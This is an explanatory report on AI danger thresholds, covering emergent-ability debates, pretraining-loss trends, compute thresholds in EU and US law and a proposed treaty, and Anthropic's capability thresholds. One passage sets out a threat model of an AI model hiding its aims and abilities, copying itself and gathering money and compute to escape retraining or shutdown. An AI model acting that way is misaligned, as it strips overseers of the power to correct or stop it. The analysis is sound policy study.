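In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates the jumps. They argue, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that scores counting only exact answers rise suddenly while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, if a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives no credit for a partly correct answer, a model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time will get the whole number right 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per digit, its success rate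 rises to 11 percent, and at 95 percent per digit, to 60 percent.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six of the tasks, they found that models' prediction error was already falling while test scores were still near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

Later research suggests that the choice of metric explains only some jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports sudden improvement on two large exams once prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists other tasks that still show jumps, such as modular arithmetic. It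 also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. If four successively larger models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the statistic would fall below their cutoff, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Chance can also affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to do addition many times, changing only the random starting values. The results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. A developer could therefore train the same design twice and get an ability in only one of the runs. The experiment shows that real jumps can happen, but because it used small models and narrow tasks, it doesn't show how common they are in frontier AI.

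For cooperation, whether a metric improves smoothly matters less than whether anyone can use it to predict a dangerous ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones and looking inside models for signs of progress that come before the visible jump. That could give developers early warning. However, Wei and colleagues found that they could not use the smooth improvement in prediction error to predict the scale at which test scores would rise.

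### Capability against time

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and developers reward it for success. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures the model's error in predicting unseen text after pretraining, so a lower loss is better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70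 and 0.68.

METR researchers then fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times as fast, depending on how it fits the trend.

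The cause of the steep fall in OpenAI's loss is uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, part of the fall is catch-up, and the faster pace may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

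Loss and capability also don't always change together. Two indices that combine many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own, show no change of pace when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so their test results can improve while loss barely changes.

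Measures of AI capability differ on whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, which used coding problems and allowed only five attempts and no external tools, showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of OpenAI's instead of a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

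Whether progress looks sudden can depend on the units used to measure it. METR's "time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated it for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise in the first range may therefore require only a modest improvement.

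Faster progress gives developers less time to notice that they are approaching a danger threshold, though it doesn't by itself create one or change where it lies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger secret lead before its rival notices.

### Why harm might jump

The strongest argument against sudden jumps in capability is also an argument for sudden jumps in harm. A ten-step biological attack, like a ten-digit answer, can fail because of one mistake, so steady improvement at each step can produce a sharp rise in the chance of overall success. Testers can choose to give partial credit for an answer, but an attack that fails at the ninth step may hurt nobody, so the jump in harm is real.

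The table shows this for an attack with ten steps, all of which must succeed. The last column is for the case where 1,000 groups try independently and one success is enough for a catastrophe.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost 100% |
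| 95% | 60% | Almost 100% |

A single attacker becomes dangerous mainly once the model's success rate at each step exceeds 80 percent. With 1,000 attackers, the danger rises steeply between 40 and 60 percent. Giving more people access to a model can therefore lower the success rate at which it becomes dangerous, even if the model stays the same.

Some attackers don't need AI for every step. A group that can already do nine of ten steps reliably will succeed as often as the model gets the tenth right, so its chances rise steadily as the model improves. If different groups lack different steps, total harm may also rise smoothly. But if many groups lack the same step, one new model could supply it to all of them at once.

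There is little direct evidence on whether AI danger has a sharp threshold. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The exercise used the much weaker models of that time and covered planning but not laboratory work, so it cannot show how many steps of an attack present models leave unsolved.

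Another argument for a sharp threshold is that a small increase in capability could let a model escape correction. Developers can recover from a model's mistakes as long as they can retrain it or switch it off. If it can hide its aims, copy itself elsewhere and obtain the money and computing power to keep running, they may be unable to do either, and the damage may be permanent.

The argument shows that the stakes change, but not that they change at a single level of capability. Escape takes several skills, and how much of each a model needs depends on the security it has to defeat. A model might also be able to escape before it can do lasting damage or resist a determined effort to shut it down. Early escapes would then serve as warnings. The threshold is sharpest if models learn to hide their abilities before they can escape, because developers would see no failed attempts.

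Recursive self-improvement is the best-known argument for a sudden catastrophe. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The first five generations take about 40 months, and all later ones, however many, take less than 20 months more. In practice, the need to build chips and run experiments would eventually interrupt this pattern. If each generation instead takes as long as the last, progress continues at a steady rate.

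This argument concerns how fast AI capability grows. Even if harm rose smoothly with capability, self-improvement could take the world from little harm to a great deal within months. That would create a sharp threshold in time, and perhaps also one in capability, at the level where AI can do enough of the research to shorten the development of each new generation.

The evidence so far suggests that AI is partly speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time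 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved most at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and remain weaker at judgments such as choosing what to research. Progress could speed up abruptly if judgment is the last missing step in automating AI research and models acquire it. But if people can supply the judgment while AI does everything else, much of the speed-up will come earlier and more gradually.

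### Why harm might build up gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve those interests. Competition pushes companies and states to keep replacing people, since those that keep them in roles AI can fill faster or more cheaply fall behind. The changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer depend on human labour may use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

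Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose the power to intervene along with their other influence, so they might be unable to stop this process even if they saw it happening. Their case rests on reasoning about institutions, and nobody has measured how far governments would stop serving citizens whose labour they didn't need. Even if they are right, there may be a point after which people can no longer reverse the process. People could pass that point without noticing, because each change before and after it would look much like the last.

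*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed.

Gradual harms from AI can cause a sudden collapse if they accumulate faster than society can repair them. For example, if society can repair five units of damage a year, nothing builds up when AI causes four, but when AI causes six, the damage grows by one unit a year. A society that can survive 20 units then collapses after 20 years, even though the newest model may be little more capable than the previous year's.

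Ordinary misuse offers a simpler case for a gradual rise in danger. Fraudsters can do somewhat more harm with each improvement in AI, even if no system passes a critical level, and more people can join in as access gets cheaper. This pattern fits harms that consist of many separate crimes. It fits an engineered pandemic less well, because one success among many attempts could be enough.

In all these gradual cases, harm depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how capable the best system is. Pausing the training of new models would leave much of that harm in place, as with the state hazard in Gan's model. One careful developer could still reduce the total harm, which it could not do under the weakest-link rule.

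### How far experts disagree

Surveys give a rough idea of how uncertain the danger is, but the best-known ones cover how likely a catastrophe is, not the level of capability at which it would begin. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered questions in late 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more. About 15 percent of those invited took part, and worry about AI may have made people more or less likely to reply.

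The respondents also considered an argument that AI could automate most research and make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority thought there was at least about an even chance that this was broadly right, but a large minority thought it unlikely, so they disagreed about how abruptly AI capability would grow.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for a tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results.

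| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The participants spent months exchanging arguments and could earn rewards for persuading each other, but the two groups' views barely converged. Both surveys predate the AI systems that transformed mathematics and programming, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would think now.

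The disagreement matters more than the averages, because the dividing line in the Barrett–Dannenberg model is proportional to the expected loss. If two developers differed only on the chance of extinction, and by as much as the medians in the first row, one would hold back at up to about eight times as much threshold uncertainty as the other. The surveys also understate the uncertainty about where a threshold lies, because two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may expect it at very different levels of capability.

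### What each shape means for cooperation

The three developers in the previous section each gain 5 from a step ahead and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If there were no threshold and the same loss were spread evenly over 40 steps, each developer would lose 2.5 per step. This equals the expected loss per step when a single threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the 40 steps. A developer that cares only about its average payoff therefore has the same incentive in both cases.

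Narrowing the range of possible thresholds can help if AI danger has a sharp threshold, but not if harm rises evenly, because then there is no threshold to find. Gradual harm does produce visible damage, which could persuade doubters that the danger is real. However, the simulated disasters in Milinski's climate experiment had only a temporary effect.

If each step does more harm than the one before, every developer eventually wants to stop, but later than is best for the group. Suppose the first step does 0.25 units of harm to each developer, the second 0.5, the third 0.75 and so on. A developer will continue until about the twentieth step, whereas the group would do best to stop after the sixth. Harm doesn't jump after the sixth step. The seventh is only slightly worse, so anyone who wants to continue can argue that one more will hardly matter.

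If danger rises smoothly, developers have to agree on where to stop. Under Pachocki's proposal, they would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A numerical limit could become a focal point for agreement, but capability can keep rising at a fixed loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss has risen 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best of these models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

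A cap would also push developers towards methods it does not cover. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Developers under a cap would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, despite the alignment problems it brings. They could also look for better training methods while they waited, then move quickly once the limit rose.

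There may be several danger thresholds, such as separate ones for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model can be far from one and past another, so no single scale can measure how close it is to all of them. In a negotiation, each party may insist on the threshold that matters most to it and resist the others.

Having several dangers can also make restraint easier. Suppose the three developers face two separate catastrophes, each with a loss of 100 and a threshold somewhere in the next 40 steps. Either danger alone gives a developer an expected loss of 2.5 from the next step, which is too small to stop it. Together they give an expected loss of 5, which equals the developer's gain from the step, and a third such danger would make it hold back. Developers that judge each danger separately could conclude every time that the next step is worth taking.

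Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts of frontier AI cannot yet name all the harms whose probabilities they would want to estimate. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the odds and costs of each. This could identify dangers that developers now leave out of their calculations and show that some feared dangers are less likely than they seem.

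## Compute thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss are only a proposal, but several governments already regulate AI by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Laws in Europe and the United States place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. Such a threshold doesn't reveal where the danger threshold lies, but it could help rivals cooperate if it gave them a common place to stop or let each see what the others were building.

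### How to count training compute

Most of the calculations in AI training are floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a cluster of 10,000 would take about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

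Developers can estimate the number of operations needed to train a model before they start. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure in its database of large models.

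There is no standard way to count training compute, and the main dispute is over what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because, when they wrote, later training usually added only about 1 percent to the total. California and New York also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble of the EU's law mentions the compute used to generate artificial training data. The lawmakers' approach works better now, because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between some models.

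*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but its developer knows roughly how much computing power training will need. Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out computing power could confirm the amount without revealing a customer's secrets. Large training runs are also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability among the reasons to regulate compute, along with the small number of companies in the chip supply chain.

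### What crossing a line triggers

The four best-known legal lines use two numbers.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, maintain security | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
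| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the duties for designated models and those above the threshold applied from August 2025, and companies had another year to comply.

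President Biden's order of October 2023 also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. No federal law replaced its reporting requirements, and states wrote their own.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers once they start training a model that they intend to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of these requirements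 and also requires large developers to disclose who owns them.

None of these thresholds limits the size of the model a developer can train, as long as the developer carries out its duties. New York comes closest to a prohibition, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. Penalties are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it.

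*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdown. The federal government, which has a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, would oppose any binding requirement.

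In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a stronger use of a compute threshold. Developers would have to let outsiders test models above it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block the release of any model that failed.

### A treaty that would cap compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would impose a worldwide ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and on more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be free of controls. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a similar ban.

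The cap is lower than the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its members to scrap warships they already had.

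To make cheating slow, the treaty would ban clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster needs about a week to reach 10²² operations and, at that rate, about two years to reach 10²⁴.

A cap this low might keep everyone safe, but if the danger threshold is unlikely to lie just above it, a country that slightly exceeded the cap would barely increase its own expected loss. The treaty therefore has to give countries a reason to stop there. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, a rule similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A country that persisted in building superintelligence would face sanctions or, eventually, action to disable its facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

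Researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds should ever determine what developers may do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a dangerous activity can go ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using compute to trigger a pause, because capability evaluations cannot cover every risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on capability, but note that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse to stop a harmless model or to discover a dangerous one too late. Someone who thinks the danger threshold may be close, and that crossing it would be irreversible, has more reason to accept a crude limit.

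### Did the round numbers become focal points?

Lawmakers within the United States did converge, through copying and negotiation. California and New York both adopted the revoked federal order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and they define a frontier model almost identically. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the original act on condition that legislators amend it, and that most of the amendments aligned it with California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

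The EU's threshold is still ten times lower than the American one, and the United States and China have not agreed on any threshold. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that listed training compute as one of several criteria for identifying "critical AI". A shared American definition makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several states, but it doesn't settle the level of compute at which rival countries would expect each other to stop.

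Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. This is a serious criticism if the threshold is supposed to track risk. It matters less if the threshold is a focal point, because a number can be easy to agree on even if it isn't the right one.

Developers have not stopped at either threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that may have been. It includes Chinese models from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu as well as American ones. When Hooker wrote in 2024, no deployed model had reached 10²⁶. Epoch estimates that xAI has since used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, and that Anthropic may have used 1.5 × 10²⁶ to train Claude Opus 4.

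The list covers only models that may have exceeded the threshold, so it cannot show whether some smaller companies stayed just below it to avoid the paperwork. It does show that the leading developers did not stop at the threshold. This is a weak test of whether a compute threshold could restrain developers, since none of these laws required them to stop and exceeding the threshold added little burden.

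Outsiders also have difficulty telling which companies have crossed a threshold. Many companies don't publish their training compute, so Epoch infers it for some models from their test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, it considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible, a range that includes the American threshold of 10²⁶. If rivals agreed to stop at that threshold, they would need better information to know whether anyone had cheated.

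The number of models above the thresholds will probably keep rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. These forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2026. If they are roughly right, regulators will have to either raise the thresholds or supervise many models far behind the frontier.

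### How efficiency gains move the lines

The same amount of compute produces more capable models every year, because researchers find better training methods and better data. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same capability needs 1/27 as much compute after three years.

Suppose a model needed 10²⁶ operations to train when President Biden signed his order in October 2023. If efficiency improved threefold a year, an equally capable model would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, which is below both the American and EU thresholds. It would need 1.3 × 10²⁵ if efficiency improved twofold a year, and 8 × 10²³ if it improved fivefold. The threefold estimate is more than two years old. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and if better methods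 caused part of that, the current rate could be higher.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. A regulator who wants a compute threshold to keep tracking the same thing therefore has to decide what it should track.

| Years since the line was set at 10²⁶ | Line that tracks a fixed capability | Line that tracks the largest training runs |
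|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, the two lines differ by a factor of more than 1,700. The danger threshold is a level of capability, so a line meant to stay below it should fall over time, unless safety research or stronger defences raise that threshold. Political pressure is mostly to raise the line instead. The news service MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher line to reduce the burden on their own companies. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, so that the definition keeps covering models "at the frontier", which also favours a higher line.

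Updates to these thresholds have been slow. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, despite calls from experts and governments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for the treaty, because it is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. The treaty's technical body could pause a run between 10²² operations and the cap if the model showed worrying abilities, but smaller runs would need no oversight. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to reduce its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues therefore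 want to ban research that makes training more efficient. They worry especially about sudden breakthroughs, which would give governments less time to adjust than a steady decline in the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Developers can also get more capability without a large training run of their own through distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a bigger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can keep a capable model under a threshold. Unless a rule also counts the compute used to train the bigger model, the small model's low compute total makes it look harmless.

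A third method is to use more compute when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though an old model may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. If a threshold counted this compute, the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. Developers could not calculate it in advance, and being able to do so was the main advantage that attracted lawmakers to compute.

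### The case for a first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because small models now often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This example compares the models' size, not their training compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on more data, but it still shows that good data and methods can make up for a great deal of size. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to cover a certain share of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures of risk.

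Heim and Koessler reply that compute only needs to serve as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators examine. More precise measures, such as capability evaluations, should then determine what safeguards a model needs. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some time on reports and tests. They agree that efficiency gains weaken the connection between compute and risk, but expect this to happen gradually, so that regulators can update the threshold.

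Their defence is convincing for existing laws, as long as the most dangerous models are usually among the largest. It is weaker for models that fall below the threshold. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models individually, but California's definition depends on compute alone. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that they might need to legislate again. The defence doesn't apply to the treaty's cap, where compute alone normally determines whether a training run can go ahead.

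A compute threshold used as a first filter could help rivals cooperate by revealing dangerous projects early. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing only if each learns of the other's progress soon enough. California's law does little to help rivals learn sooner, because developers publish their reports when they deploy a model, and the state must keep their assessments of internal models confidential. Biden's order required notice of training plans, but only to the US government, so it would not have reassured China. The treaty would put inspectors from both countries at every sizeable training run, which would give each side far more information about the other than any compute threshold now in law.

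## Capability thresholds set by AI companies

Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, so AI companies base their safety policies on capability. These policies rely largely on if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before it continues training or releases the model. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer might first have to block requests for such help and protect the model against theft.

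Companies can make if-then commitments even if they disagree about the danger threshold. A company that doubts AI will ever help anyone build a biological weapon can readily promise safeguards because it expects never to need them, and a rival that expects AI to have this ability next year gets a promise it thinks will soon apply. Both companies must still recognise the ability when a model has it, and be willing to pay for the safeguards then.

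In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that set capability thresholds. It promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within eight months. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish similar frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025.

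### The current thresholds

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises three of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Danger | Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
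| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep or improve existing safeguards, such as filters and security controls | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | AI can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same for well-funded groups |
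| Automated AI research | AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test models for misalignment | The same for groups backed by leading states, for malicious employees and for the AI itself |

A fourth threshold covers AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could sabotage those companies' work. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Stelling and colleagues list them among the risks that the companies' frameworks tend to focus on.

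OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the triggers at all three companies as clear but internal. When a model reaches one, its developer must strengthen its own safeguards, but no other company has to do anything. The companies also treat each hazard separately. For example, none of the frameworks has an explicit trigger for a case Mengesha describes, in which a model escapes its developer's control but then fails to improve itself.

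### A threshold that Anthropic reworded four times

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, because AI that speeds up its own development could outpace efforts to test it. The company has reworded the threshold repeatedly since then.

| Date | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI can fully automate entry-level research work, or it dramatically accelerates the growth of effective compute |
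| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Overall capabilities improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | As before, but progress must be twice as fast as it has ever been without AI's help, as well as twice as fast as it would now be without it |

The April change rules out a much weaker reading. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and better methods triple what each unit of computing power achieves, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. Two years of such progress would be an 81-fold increase. To reach that in one year while computing power still only triples, better methods must contribute a factor of 27, which is three years' worth at the normal rate.

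In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra research labour this would take. Finding better methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. On the same assumption, doubling researchers' labour would speed up overall progress by only about 20 percent. Cotra thinks the labour required today may be nearer ten times the old amount, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

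The July change covers a different case, in which AI doubles the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might then continue at its old rate. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Both changes exclude cases that someone might have counted as crossing the threshold, and Anthropic made them within months of declaring it met. The company published its reasons each time, and the changes don't show that it was trying to avoid the threshold. But a rival relying on Anthropic's promise in February would have had to guess how the company would interpret it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants them to meet a much higher standard when they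 do so in response to a pending event.

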